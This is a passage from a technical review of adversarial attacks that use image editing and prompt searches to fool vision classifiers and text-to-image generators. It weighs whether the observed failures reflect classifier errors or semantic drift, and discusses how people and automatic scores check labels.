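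Liu and colleagues wrote four general instructions themselves: "make it at night", "make it in snow", "make it a sketch painting" and "make it a vintage photo". GPT-4 writes the fifth for each photograph, using the name of the class and a caption from the model BLIP-2. Its suggestions included adding bamboo behind a panda and filling a tub with water around two dogs. GPT-4 received 50 worked examples and a list of rules. The edit must not turn a beer glass into a wine glass or recolour a green mamba, a naturally green snake, and the scene must stay plausible. At least one of the examples breaks these rules by putting a bug on the hood of a car on Mars. The rules apply only to the wording of the instruction, so the search can still change the object afterwards.

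### Results with and without defences

Liu and colleagues attacked six networks with 5,000 ImageNet photographs and averaged the results over the five instructions. They tested the networks without a defence, after adversarial training (training on attacked images), and behind DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image before classification. Over all 22 combinations, the attack reduced accuracy from 73.97% to 16.90%. The next most effective attack in their main comparison was StAdv, which bends small parts of the image and reduced accuracy to 37.81%.

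That overall average hides large differences between the defences. Averaging the results by type of defence gives the following accuracies.

| Classifiers | Original photographs | AutoAttack | LPA | Instruct2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six without a defence | 80.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Ten with adversarial training | 69.7% | 46.0% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Six behind DiffPure | 75.0% | 74.3% | 73.0% | 50.2% |

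AutoAttack is a standard set of pixel attacks, limited here to changes of 4 out of 255 brightness levels. LPA also computes noise for the pixels, but under the same LPIPS limit of 0.3 as Instruct2Attack. A Swin-L network that led a public ranking of robust ImageNet classifiers had an accuracy of 59.56% under AutoAttack, 4.98% under Instruct2Attack and 1.40% under LPA. Because LPA lowered accuracy even further without semantic edits, most of the gap between AutoAttack and Instruct2Attack seems to come from the looser limit rather than the instruction.

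Instruct2Attack reduced Swin-L's accuracy to 55.18% when DiffPure defended the model, compared with 73.56% for the next best attack. Liu and colleagues reason that purification is less likely to remove a natural change than a layer of noise. That is plausible, but purification wouldn't undo drift either.

The attack in those tests didn't account for the defence. Liu and colleagues also ran an adaptive version, which includes DiffPure in the gradient calculation, on 200 photographs with the snow instruction. With the defence in place, accuracy fell from 43.5% to 7.0% for ResNet-18, from 52.5% to 9.0% for ResNet-50 and from 52.0% to 20.5% for Swin-B. An adaptive LPA attack left Swin-B with 62.5% accuracy.

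Adversarial training made the networks slightly more vulnerable to Instruct2Attack. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that such training reduces accuracy on natural images. Drift is another possible explanation, because adversarially trained networks tend to rely more on features that people can see, so a search against one is more likely to remove those features from the picture.

The pictures also transferred to other networks. Among adversarially trained networks, average accuracy on pictures made against a different network was 39.90%, compared with 60.75% for StAdv. Among undefended networks, StAdv was slightly more effective, with an average accuracy of 54.71% compared with 57.15% for the edited pictures. Liu and colleagues' most striking figure is an 82.58% success rate on ResNet-18 for pictures made against Swin-L. But this is 100% minus the accuracy of 17.42%, so it includes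 photographs that ResNet-18 would have misclassified without the edits. The network seems to be the adversarially trained ResNet-18, which misclassified 47% of the original photographs.

In a test on Places365, a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene, the edits reduced undefended networks to below 1% accuracy. Edits are especially prone to making these labels wrong, because the labels describe the surroundings that the instruction changes. For example, "Make it in snow" can turn a field into a snowfield, which is a separate category in Places365.

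### What the plain edit shows

In a separate test on 500 photographs, Liu and colleagues switched the parts of the attack on and off. They used the snow instruction and attacked undefended networks.

| Pictures | ResNet-18 accuracy | Swin-L accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 69.6% | 82.4% |
| Plain edit | 64.0% | 82.4% |
| Search over the text weights, β | 24.8% | 54.2% |
| Search over the image weights, α | 19.0% | 36.0% |
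| Search over both | 2.0% | 8.8% |

The snow itself lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 5.6 percentage points and did not lower Swin-L's, while optimizing the weights lowered them by 62.0 and 73.6 points. This counts against Liu and colleagues' belief that the failures reflect biases in the training data, where some combinations, such as night or snowy scenes, are less common. If rare combinations were the main problem, ordinary snow should have lowered accuracy more.

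Searching over the image weights was more effective than searching over the text weights, but it also carries a greater risk that the label no longer fits the edited image. "Make it in snow" doesn't name the object, so the editor has to rely on the photograph to draw the cat. The text term of the formula can't make up for a weaker image term, because it is the difference between two predictions that both use the photograph, and the subtraction cancels much of what they share. If the search lowers α over the cat's head, the editor has less information about what kind of head to draw. In the SynCDR experiments with paintings of birds, some birds already lost their category at an image weight of 1. In Instruct2Attack, the image weight falls below 1 wherever α is less than 0.67.

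The results for the text weights alone are therefore better evidence against the classifier. With α fixed at 1, a β entry of 1 keeps the plain edit at that point in the latent, and an entry of 0 leaves only the guidance from the photograph. The search can produce something like a patchwork of snowy and unedited areas, both of which should still show the cat. Yet ResNet-18's accuracy was 39 points lower than with the plain edit. But 4,096 separate weights can also encode a fine pattern that has little to do with snow, which would make the attack closer to pixel noise than to a change in the weather.

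Liu and colleagues could have separated these causes further by setting the arrays to random values with the same averages as the optimized ones. That would measure the damage from weaker guidance in general. Another option is to keep α at 1 over the object and let the search change only the surroundings. Hu and colleagues do something related when they generate pictures from text, using a mask M to control how far the prompt guides each region:

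ε = (1 − M) · ε_unconditional + M · ε_conditional

They set the mask in advance, and its purpose is to let the attack make better use of the background.

Instruct2Attack relies on the LPIPS limit to keep the object recognizable, but the limit is not very strict. Plain edits have an average distance of 0.29 from their photographs, so the attack may change a picture about as much as an ordinary edit does. The limit applies to the whole picture and doesn't control what changes. An attack could leave out most of the snow, change the cat instead, and stay within the limit.

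Liu and colleagues varied the limit for ResNet-18 and measured image quality with FID, which is higher when the statistics of two sets of images differ more.

| LPIPS limit | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.6% | 34.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 44.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.0% | 56.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 73.4 |
| 1.0 (in effect no limit) | 0.2% | 82.3 |

The paper says that stronger attacks come with a lower FID, but FID rises in its results, which means image quality gets worse. At high limits, the requested edit could also fail. The result at a limit of 0.1 is the most useful for judging the classifier. This limit allows only about a third of the change made by a typical plain edit, and accuracy still fell to 15.6%. A limit this low reduces how far the image can drift, but also how much snow the edit can add.

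Liu and colleagues don't report having people check the labels for any of these pictures, and an LPIPS distance can't establish which class a person would see. An unknown share of the failures may therefore be drift.

### How little the wording matters

If the instruction were important to the attack, some instructions should work much better than others. The averages over all networks and defences hardly differ, however:

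| Instruction | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| "make it a vintage photo" | 15.41% |
| "make it a sketch painting" | 16.40% |
| "make it at night" | 17.45% |
| Written by GPT-4 for the photograph | 17.59% |
| "make it in snow" | 17.64% |

The five instructions performed similarly even behind DiffPure, where their averages ranged only from 48.5% to 52.0%. About half of the predictions stayed correct there, so the attack's near-constant success elsewhere cannot fully explain the similarity. GPT-4's instructions, which fit each photograph, had no clear advantage over four that fit any photograph.

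The wording of the instruction determines what kind of edit the picture shows but has little influence on whether the attack works. This limits what a tester can learn from the wording. Swin-L did just as well on plain snow edits as on the originals, so a successful attack using "Make it in snow" doesn't show that the classifier has trouble with snow. The failure depends on 8,192 weights that nobody can interpret and that the program computed for one photograph and one array of noise.

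### Rewritten captions without feedback

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the words and uses no feedback from the classifier. BLIP-2 first captions a photograph. A fine-tuned LLaMA-7B language model then rewrites one part of the caption: the subject, the object, the background, an adjective or the medium (such as photo or painting). A filter is supposed to discard rewrites that would change the class.

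Stable Diffusion then redraws the photograph to match the new caption. To keep the rest of the picture similar, the program first finds noise and blank-text embeddings from which Stable Diffusion can reproduce the photograph. It then copies attention patterns from that reproduction while generating the edited version, which preserves the layout. Changing the background requires less copying than changing an adjective, so the program tries several amounts of copying and uses CLIP to check that the picture changed in the same way as the caption.

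Prabhu and colleagues started with 750 photographs from 15 ImageNet classes, such as dog sled and howler monkey, for which classifiers are known to rely on the surroundings. They made 781 edited pictures and tested four models.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Reconstructed without an edit | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
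| One random word replaced | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
| Caption rewritten by LLaMA | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

The reconstructions pass through the same generator with the caption unchanged. Accuracy on them is almost the same as on the originals, so the artifacts the generator leaves don't explain the drops in accuracy.

The drops in accuracy are small, between 4 and 8 percentage points, and drift could explain much of them. Fifteen people looked at 50 of the edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95% on average. If the other 5% no longer show the class and the classifiers correctly reject them all, ConvNeXt's accuracy would fall from 85.4% to about 81.2% without any new errors, which matches the observed figure. The same calculation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.9% to 75.9%, which is about two thirds of its actual drop. The 5% is a rough estimate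 from a small sample, and people might also have rejected some of the unedited photographs.

The mix of classes may also have added to the losses. For example, the method produced many edits of swimming caps, which were among the hardest pictures for the classifiers, and few of hockey pucks.

Drift sometimes came from an edit whose wording seemed harmless. For the class "space bar", one rewrite turned a typewriter into a stapler, which has no space bar. In a picture labelled "miniskirt", changing "woman" to "middle-aged woman" made the generator change her clothes too. The caption filter can't prevent this second kind of error, because the new caption fits the label and the problem arises only in the picture.

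The individual patterns are more useful than the averages. When Prabhu and colleagues replaced the huskies in front of a dog sled with schnauzers, ResNet-50 no longer recognized the sled. Its confidence also fell with other common sled-dog breeds. A tester can photograph a sled pulled by these dogs to check whether the weakness is real, which isn't possible with an array of guidance weights.

### Rewriting the instruction from the classifier's scores

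Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, do search over the wording. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack needs only the classifier's confidence scores and allows at most 100 queries per photograph. It gives each instruction p the score

J(p) = max over c ≠ y of F_c(G(x, p)) − F_y(G(x, p))

where G(x, p) is the photograph x after the edit and F_c is the classifier's confidence in class c. A positive score means that some other class has overtaken the correct one. The editor is FLUX.2, a much newer model than InstructPix2Pix, and the instructions come from Gemma 4, a language model that can also read images.

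In each round, Gemma 4 proposes one change of background, one change of weather or atmosphere and one change of material or colour. In an invented example with a cat on a sofa, the three instructions and their scores might be:

- "Place it in a train station", −0.50
- "Add evening mist", −0.20
- "Make the fur damp and darker", −0.60

The mist instruction comes closest to fooling the classifier, so the program starts from that and tries adding the other instructions. Mist and the station together score −0.10, an improvement, so it keeps both. Adding the damp fur lowers the score to −0.15, so it drops the fur. This has used five queries. In the next round, Gemma 4 receives the scores, writes more specific versions of the mist instruction and avoids what the losing instructions had in common. The combination of mist and station also carries over.

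On 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, the attack had a higher success rate than four earlier query-based attacks against each of eight classifiers. The best of the four, MCGAttack, reached 82.6% against ResNet-50 but only 23.8% against a Swin network. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between Instruct2Attack and AutoAttack, because most earlier attacks of this type are limited to small pixel changes, while an editor that can replace the whole background has far more freedom.

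Song, Go and Jung take more precautions against drift than Liu and colleagues. They don't allow Gemma 4 to write instructions that replace the object with a different one or add an object from another class. If an instruction names another ImageNet class anyway (0.9% to 6.5% of cases), the program doesn't count a prediction of that class as a success. This prevents a false success when the instruction adds a snowplow to the picture, but not when the editor adds one without being instructed to.

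The program also shows Gemma 4 each misclassified picture next to its original and asks whether the main subject is still the same and whether the edit looks plausible. If Gemma 4 rejects the picture, the program records the objection and continues the search. This filter is sensible, but Gemma 4 also writes the editing instructions, so it may overlook the same problems when it judges the results. The search also submits new pictures until one passes, which gives pictures that have drifted too far from the original repeated chances to be accepted by mistake.

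The three kinds of edit differ in how likely they are to make the original label invalid. A new background can leave the object untouched, but mist can hide it, and a new colour or material changes the object itself. Prabhu and colleagues count a purple howler monkey as a failure because real howler monkeys aren't purple, and GPT-4's rules for Instruct2Attack exclude changing the green mamba's colour for a similar reason. Separate success rates for each kind of edit, with human labels, would be more informative than one overall rate.

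Because the result is a readable instruction, a tester can also apply it to other photographs. Song, Go and Jung tried this on 21,500 photographs from 430 classes and report that an instruction found on one image often worked on others of the same class, and sometimes against other classifiers. This is better evidence of a general weakness than a single misclassified picture, provided the original labels still fit the other edited photographs. Their main search used one fixed random seed for the editor, so success on many photographs also makes it less likely that a particular array of noise caused the errors.

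Newer editors still make unrequested changes. *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses an editor called Flux Kontext to make pairs of images, and notes that the editor doesn't always follow its instructions. A language model therefore writes roughly five yes-or-no questions for each edit, covering what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. A second model answers them from the edited picture, and the program discards the picture if any answer is wrong.

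*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) instead checks where the picture changed. For edits by FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, a detector and a segmentation model outline the object the instruction refers to, and the edit passes only if the picture changed enough inside the outline and very little outside it. For a change of background, a tester could outline the animal and reject any picture in which it has changed noticeably. That wouldn't help with edits to colour or material, which are supposed to change the animal.

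## Experiments that look for the generator's failures

If a prompt asks for a cat and a classifier doesn't find one, a researcher who trusts the classifier will blame the generator. Several groups have built searches on that assumption. Their methods are much like the attacks on classifiers, but they are looking for drift, so a picture that still shows a cat is a false alarm. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, call their system SAGE. (The first author is not the Liu of Instruct2Attack.)

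### One extra vector after "A photo of a cat"

SAGE leaves the word "cat" alone and adds one adjustable vector v to the end of the prompt. The search runs as follows:

1. The program sets every entry of v to zero and fixes the initial noise.
2. It generates a picture and adds up the probabilities that several classifiers give to "cat".
3. It computes how that sum depends on v and moves every entry a small step in the direction that lowers it.
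4. It cuts off anything outside the range from −2.5 to 2.5 and repeats, up to 250 times.

This is projected gradient descent, a standard pixel attack, applied to text:

v ← clip(v + r · α · sign(∇ᵥJ), −2.5, 2.5), with J = −(P₁ + … + P_q)

P_i is the i-th classifier's probability for the class, α is 0.001, and r is a new random number between 0 and 1 at each step, which helps the search escape dead ends. At these settings no entry can move further than 0.25 from zero, so the limit of 2.5 is never reached. The vector v is one position of the text embedding, since the formulas attach it to the text encoder's output, although Liu and colleagues call it a token embedding.

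They ran 512 searches over 20 everyday classes, such as cat, car and chair. They tested each vector on 100 pictures made with fresh noise and counted the search as successful if more than 80% of the pictures failed. By human judgement, 87.5% of the searches succeeded on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 84.2% on DeepFloyd IF, while random vectors never did. So a vector found with one array of noise can make most pictures from the prompt fail, even though the prompt still contains the word "cat".

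A targeted version replaces the cat with something else. One vector turned cats into cars, yet CLIP still rated the altered prompt as closer to "A photo of a cat" (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546). A text embedding can therefore stay close to the original while the picture changes completely, so penalties like SD-NAE's optional one may not preserve the picture's subject.

Liu and colleagues also kept the plain prompt and searched the initial noise. Some of the resulting pictures were distorted, and others showed a natural-looking background with no cat. Raters confirmed 80.7% of these failures on Stable Diffusion 2.1, so an unaltered prompt doesn't guarantee an image that matches the label either. An ordinary gradient attack on the noise reached only 12.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to gradients that vanish over the many denoising steps. Lin and colleagues suspected a similar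 cause for their own weak result with noise. SAGE avoids the problem by feeding the change into a later denoising step during the search.

### Keeping classifier errors out

Early on, Liu and colleagues found that most of the pictures with a high loss were classifier errors and still showed the object. They took several measures against this:

- The search has to fool a group of models together, including a vision transformer, the object detector Detectron2 and DAT, a classifier that copes well with corrupted images.
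- They added a classifier trained only on the outlines of ImageNet pictures, which can't rely on texture.
- They counted all relevant ImageNet classes as correct, so "tabby" and "tiger cat" both pass for a cat.
- People checked the failures.

The researchers tested the outline classifier by running 40 searches with it and 40 without. People agreed that the generator had failed in 13 of the 40 cases without it (32.5%) and 31 of the 40 with it (77.5%). So without the outline classifier, about two thirds of the pictures that fooled the other models together were false alarms. The result supports the earlier prediction that drift accounts for more of the successes against better classifiers.

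Seven students did the human checks, with three rating each picture. They scored how well it matched the prompt from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a failure. The raters agreed well: for 76.2% of the pictures, at most one differed from the other two, and by only one point. But they were scoring the match with a known prompt, not naming what they saw, so a badly drawn cat might score 2 and count as a failure even if people would still recognize it as a cat. The students also probably didn't see every picture, because rating 100 pictures for each of 512 vectors would have taken about 150,000 scores for a single generator.

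### Ordinary words that remove the cat

The search for readable prompts builds a sentence one word at a time. The language model LLaMA suggests at least 100 words that could follow "A photo of a cat". The program then optimizes two vectors, one for the next word and one for the word after it, because a harmless word can make the following one more damaging. An extra term in the objective keeps the first vector close to one of LLaMA's suggestions. After up to 100 steps, the program adds the suggestion closest to that vector to the prompt. It repeats the process until the sentence is complete or has ten new words.

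Some of the failures come from ordinary prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually handles "A photo of a cat and fish", but 97% of its pictures for "A photo of a cat fighting fish" contained no cat, probably because a fighting fish is a kind of fish. When the prompt had a cat "chasing" dogs, 66% of the pictures failed, compared with 29% for a cat "playing with" dogs.

By human judgement, 59.8% of the searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 found a prompt that made the generator fail, compared with 6.4% for a simpler search that picked the most damaging suggestion at each step. However, a prompt only had to fail in more than 10% of its pictures, and some generators fail that often without any search. For five classes that Liu and colleagues chose because they were fragile, the simplest prompt gave irrelevant pictures 2.7% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% on version 1.5 and 50.5% on GLIDE. A fairer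 threshold would be relative to each generator's failure rate without a search.

Some of the failures still show the requested object. For the successful prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, people rejected 67.5% of the pictures, but the classifiers missed the object in only 45.4%. For example, the prompt "a cat drawing a flower" tends to produce a drawing of a cat and a flower. People rejected these pictures at least 95% of the time, while the classifiers usually still found the cat. The pictures don't match the prompt, but they still show the intended class, so this isn't semantic drift.

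Liu and colleagues think many of these errors begin in the text encoder. DeepFloyd, which uses a much larger language model as its encoder, had a failure rate of 26.5% on prompts that confuse a noun with its verb, compared with 90.4% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. But their search still succeeded 52.1% of the time when they ran it on DeepFloyd itself.

### Halfway between "basket" and "lamp"

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, use gradients to choose words directly. Their method, Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM), gives every word i in the vocabulary a score ω_i for each position in the prompt and turns the scores into weights:

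p_i = exp((ω_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((ω_j + g_j)/τ)

This is the Gumbel-Softmax. The random numbers g_i make the search try different words, and the temperature τ sets how much of the weight goes to the word with the highest total. The generator then receives the weighted average of all the word embeddings. Suppose the only two words are "basket", with a total of 2, and "lamp", with a total of 1. A temperature of 1 gives a blend of 73% basket and 27% lamp, and a temperature of 0.1 gives more than 99.99% basket. The blend changes smoothly with the scores, so the program can compute a gradient, and at a low temperature the blend is almost the embedding of a single real word.

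The program adjusts the scores for 100 steps to reduce

max(0, h_y − max over i ≠ y of h_i + 30)

where h_i is a CLIP classifier's score for class i and y is the class in the original prompt. It then samples up to 100 new prompts from the final scores. Three things keep these close to the old prompt. A mask protects the name of the class, a language model penalizes words that don't follow naturally from the ones before, and a third term penalizes changes of meaning.

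Du and colleagues attacked all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with short prompts ("A photo of" and the class name) and long descriptions written by GPT-4.

| Prompts | Random changes | ATM | Similarity of ATM's prompts to the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 79.2% | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long | 41.4% | 81.2% | 0.84 |

The search raises the success rate by only 12 percentage points for short prompts but by 40 for long ones. These gains are hard to interpret, because the success rate is a share of classes and it isn't clear how many pictures had to fail for a class to count. CLIP already misclassified 18% of the pictures made from unaltered short prompts. If one failure is enough, ten such pictures would include at least one failure about 86% of the time.

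The choice of classifier matters a great deal. In a table of accuracies on unaltered short prompts, an ordinary ResNet-50 recognized 10.7% of the pictures, while the other six classifiers recognized between 77% and 84%. The low figure looks like a setup mistake, but anyone who judged the pictures with that network would have counted nearly all of them as the generator's failures. To guard against such errors, Du and colleagues repeated the count with three classifiers, and an attack succeeded only if all three missed the class. The success rate stayed at 91.1% for short prompts. For long prompts they report 81.8%, slightly more than before, although a stricter rule can't raise the rate. At least one of the three classifiers recognized 92.3% of the pictures from unaltered short prompts, so they rarely all fail on a good picture. This is fairly strong evidence that the attacks change what the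 pictures show, but it doesn't come from human labels.

It is less clear whether the generator is at fault, because many of the new prompts ask for something else. One changes a description of a warthog from "a wild pig species" to a wild rhino species and mentions warthogs only near the end, so a picture of a rhino is a reasonable response. Others ask for two things, such as a silver salmon and a feather, and the generator has plainly failed if the salmon is missing.

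Du and colleagues describe four ways in which the second word can displace the first:

- *One object forms faster.* They measured how early in denoising a picture resembles its final version. When a prompt combined "mountain" and "peafowl", almost nothing of the mountain remained, which they explain by saying that the object that forms faster takes over the outline.
- *The outlines are alike.* For the salmon and the feather, the generator draws a feather in the shape of a fish. Du and colleagues checked this by starting with the salmon prompt and switching to "a feather" after a few steps. The feather grew out of the salmon's outline, but a magician did not.
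- *The word has two meanings.* "A photo of a bat and a ball" gives a baseball bat instead of the animal.
- *The position matters.* In a description of clogs, replacing "footwear" with "pistol" gave a pistol, while putting "pistol" in place of "Dutch" left the clogs in the picture.

A feather shaped like a salmon also has no clear human label, so a classifier's answer can't really be right or wrong.

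### Losing the object without fooling a classifier

A search designed to lower a classifier's score can always exploit that classifier's weaknesses. Two other attacks avoid this by comparing only CLIP's representations of the text and images. They don't test a classifier on the generated pictures until the search is over.

Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, added five tokens to a prompt to move its text embedding away from one object and towards another. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, 26.4% of 1,000 attacks worked, meaning at least three of five pictures matched the new object and not the old one. Success depended heavily on which object was being replaced by which. A horse swimming in a lake became a swan in nine of ten attempts, but a swan never became a horse. Shahgir and colleagues attribute this to the generator favouring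 a default object when the prompt doesn't name one, as in "a ___ swimming in a lake". When the new object was closer to that default and the generator could draw it reliably, the attacks worked 60% of the time. When neither was true, they worked about 5% of the time.

Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, kept the nouns in each prompt and replaced only verbs, prepositions, adjectives and adverbs. They excluded words that a synonym model linked to the target. Even so, CLIP detected the target object in 25.7% of the pictures, compared with 0.1% for the original prompts. Changing only the prepositions gave 2.4%, and only the verbs 6.8%.

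These results are good evidence that the generator can leave out an object when the text is altered, because the search had no classifier error to exploit. But the added words often have a hidden connection to the target. Zhang and colleagues found that "deere", from the tractor maker John Deere, produced tractors, and that "pollo", the Spanish word for chicken, produced chickens. One of Shahgir and colleagues' suffixes contained "tortoise" and turned a fish into a turtle. In such cases the generator draws what the added words describe instead of what the original words describe.

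### Newer generators

Recent tests suggest that this weakness persists, though they measure it in different ways. *MetaLogic* (2025) compares pictures made from prompts that differ in grammar but have the same logical meaning. With Flux.dev and DALL-E 3, a 2023 model, the pictures failed to match in 54% of cases when only the order of the prompt's parts changed, and in 86% for the most difficult kind of rewriting. Missing objects were a common error, but the rates also include duplicated objects and changes of position, so objects may go missing much less often than the pictures fail to match.

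Vemishetty (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, found that Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and two Janus Pro models struggled to draw a single geometric shape in the right place, even without an attack. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports tests of an older generator, SDXL, on prompts with a few characters changed. When SDXL used text encoders trained to resist such changes, its pictures matched the original captions noticeably better, by CLIP score. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' view that the encoder causes part of the problem.

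*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists kinds of prompt edits by their effect on OpenAI's GPT-Image, and restating a detail already in the prompt is among those unlikely to matter. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning may therefore usually do no harm with that model. A search for the worst wording could still find failures, as it did with DeepFloyd.

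### The same gradient, the opposite verdict

SAGE and SD-NAE both start from a short prompt naming one class, fix the noise, and change a single vector to lower a classifier's probability for that class. When the classifier no longer recognizes the class, Liu and colleagues, who developed SAGE, count this as a failure of the generator, while Lin and colleagues, who developed SD-NAE, count it as a failure of the classifier.

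| | SD-NAE | SAGE, with one added vector |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The embedding of the class word | An extra vector; the class word stays |
| Starting point | The word's ordinary embedding | Zero |
| What the search has to fool | One ResNet-50 | Several models, including an outline classifier |
| Steps | 20 | Up to 250 |
| Typical limit on the change to one entry | About 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Pictures judged | Those made during the search | 100 new ones per vector |
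| What the human check keeps | Pictures that still show the class | Pictures that don't match the prompt |

The last row explains much of the disagreement, because each group discards the kind of picture that the other is looking for. Both could be right about the pictures they kept. Each group's check may also be biased towards the result it wanted. Lin and colleagues knew the class and might accept a doubtful cat, while SAGE's raters might mark down a strange-looking cat even if they would still call it a cat.

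The choice of classifiers probably matters most. SAGE's test of the outline classifier changed only the classifiers, and the share of real generator failures more than doubled. A single ResNet-50 should be easier to fool than SAGE's group of models, which favours Lin and colleagues' interpretation of their own pictures. The size of the change probably matters too. SAGE can move each entry of its vector about twelve times as far as Lin and colleagues can, although the two vectors enter the generator at different points, so the distances aren't directly comparable. A long search may also pass through both kinds of failure. After ten steps, for example, the image might show a clear cat that the classifier gets wrong, and after two hundred it might show no cat at all.

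A direct comparison would swap the models that judge the images. Researchers would run SD-NAE against SAGE's group of models and SAGE against the single ResNet-50, save the images after the same numbers of steps, and have people label them without seeing the prompt. If the judging models are the main cause of drift, it should be more common with the stronger group, whichever vector the search changes.

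To decide whether the classifier is wrong about one particular picture, a label from people who haven't seen the prompt is enough, whichever search produced the picture. Making more pictures from the same vector with fresh noise instead tests whether the altered text still reliably produces cats.

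## How people and automatic measures check the label

People's answers about a picture depend on the question. Someone shown a blurry animal will probably say yes to "Can you see a cat?" but may answer "fox" or "no idea" to "What is this?" Automatic measures cost much less than a panel of people, but most of them return a number, which the researcher still has to interpret to judge whether the label is right.

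### What to ask people

Song and colleagues let their workers choose any digit or reject the picture. When they tried the same setup on real handwritten digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels. Careless clicking therefore can't explain much of the lower agreement on the attacked pictures.

Unattacked pictures from the same generator would have been an even better control, because a generator produces some bad digits even without an attack. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) reports a test of this kind for a diffusion model trained on handwritten digits. A classifier gave 99.5% of the model's ordinary outputs the intended label, though people might have judged some of them differently. Suppose that people recognize 99% of real photographs, 94% of unattacked generated pictures and 80% of attacked ones. The generator then accounts for 5 percentage points of the loss and the search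 for 14, but a tester who left out the unattacked pictures would attribute all 19 to the search.

With so few workers, even an ambiguous picture often gets a majority. If each of five workers has a 60% chance of seeing the intended digit, there is a 68% chance that at least three will see it and the picture will count as a clear success. Requiring at least four would reduce that chance to 34%.

Knowing the intended class can bias raters, as it may have done with SD-NAE and SAGE. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) had five annotators vote on whether two images showed the "same item". Their instructions were to answer "yes" if the overall shapes closely matched. That test may work for an attack on one particular object, but it could also pass an image in which a wolf has replaced a husky.

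A tester could ask people to choose from a short list, since a button for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes isn't practical. The list would contain, in random order, the intended class, the classifier's prediction, a few similar classes, "something else" and "can't tell". The classifier's prediction has to be included so the tester can find out whether it was right.

People may not choose "can't tell" even when it is the correct answer. Fazlija and colleagues screened participants for colour-blindness by asking them to read digits on test plates. Everyone had said beforehand that they weren't colour-blind, yet 17 of the 128 people invited to the first experiment failed. Many participants who failed hadn't chosen "I don't see a digit" where they should have, which suggests that some weren't paying attention. A label study could include a few pictures of nothing recognizable and exclude raters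 who name an object in them.

Raters also need to see control pictures in the same session as the attacked ones. In six experiments, Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people each rate 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). These ratings measure visible tampering, not whether the label is correct. In four of the experiments, the real photographs averaged between 0.92 and 1.03. In the other two, which used the attacks AdvPP and ACA, they averaged only 0.59 and 0.72, although they came from the same collection. The raters had probably become more suspicious of every picture, so their scores for the attacked pictures mean little without the scores for the real ones.

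Fazlija and colleagues also point out that failing to find a difference between two groups of pictures doesn't prove they are alike. They use an equivalence test, in which the data must rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. None of the six attacks passed. The same applies to labels. Suppose people recognize 96 of 100 unattacked pictures and 93 of 100 attacked ones. The difference isn't statistically significant, but these numbers are also compatible with a true loss of 8 percentage points.

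### ImageNet-D

To build *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion, without a gradient search, to generate pictures of everyday objects from 113 classes with 547 different backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. A version of CLIP labelled 94% to 96% of these pictures correctly. The team kept only the pictures that this model and three others all misclassified. Graduate students then checked those, and the final collection has 4,835 pictures.

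Next, paid online workers judged whether they could recognize the named object in each picture and whether the object could be used as one. Each task had up to 20 pictures, including one that clearly belonged to the class, one that clearly didn't, and two that appeared twice. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed these checks. They collected ten answers per picture, and 679 qualified workers completed 1,540 tasks with 91.09% agreement.

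That many tasks can hold at most 30,800 answers, enough for about 3,080 pictures with ten answers each, so the figure comes from a sample. The checks catch workers who click at random, but not those who are too generous in accepting pictures. The example of a picture that doesn't show a chair is a ladle, which anyone paying attention will reject. A bench is harder to judge and may pass the second question because people can sit on it. Workers who had to name the object themselves would probably have agreed with the intended class less often.

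Still, the result is strong evidence of classifier error. ResNet-101, which wasn't used to choose the pictures, labelled only 12.6% of them correctly. Even if 9% no longer showed their class and the network was right to label all of those differently, it would still have mislabelled about 78% of the collection. The agreement rate doesn't measure how often the generator failed, because the students had already removed bad pictures.

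### What the automatic scores compute

A CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for a picture, u, and a text, v:

CLIP score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

*A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (2023) uses the score to measure how far five extra characters in a prompt move the pictures away from the original text. It averages the scores of 200 pictures for each method, which is a reasonable way to detect a general shift, but the score of a single picture is much less reliable. For example, ImageNet-D contains a picture of a plunger on a badminton court that CLIP classified as "tennis racket", so a label check with CLIP would wrongly reject it as drift. When Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs most similar to a picture, some matched its background instead of its object. An empty badminton court might therefore score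 well for "badminton racket".

LPIPS compares two pictures. A neural network processes both, and the program compares their features φ at several layers l:

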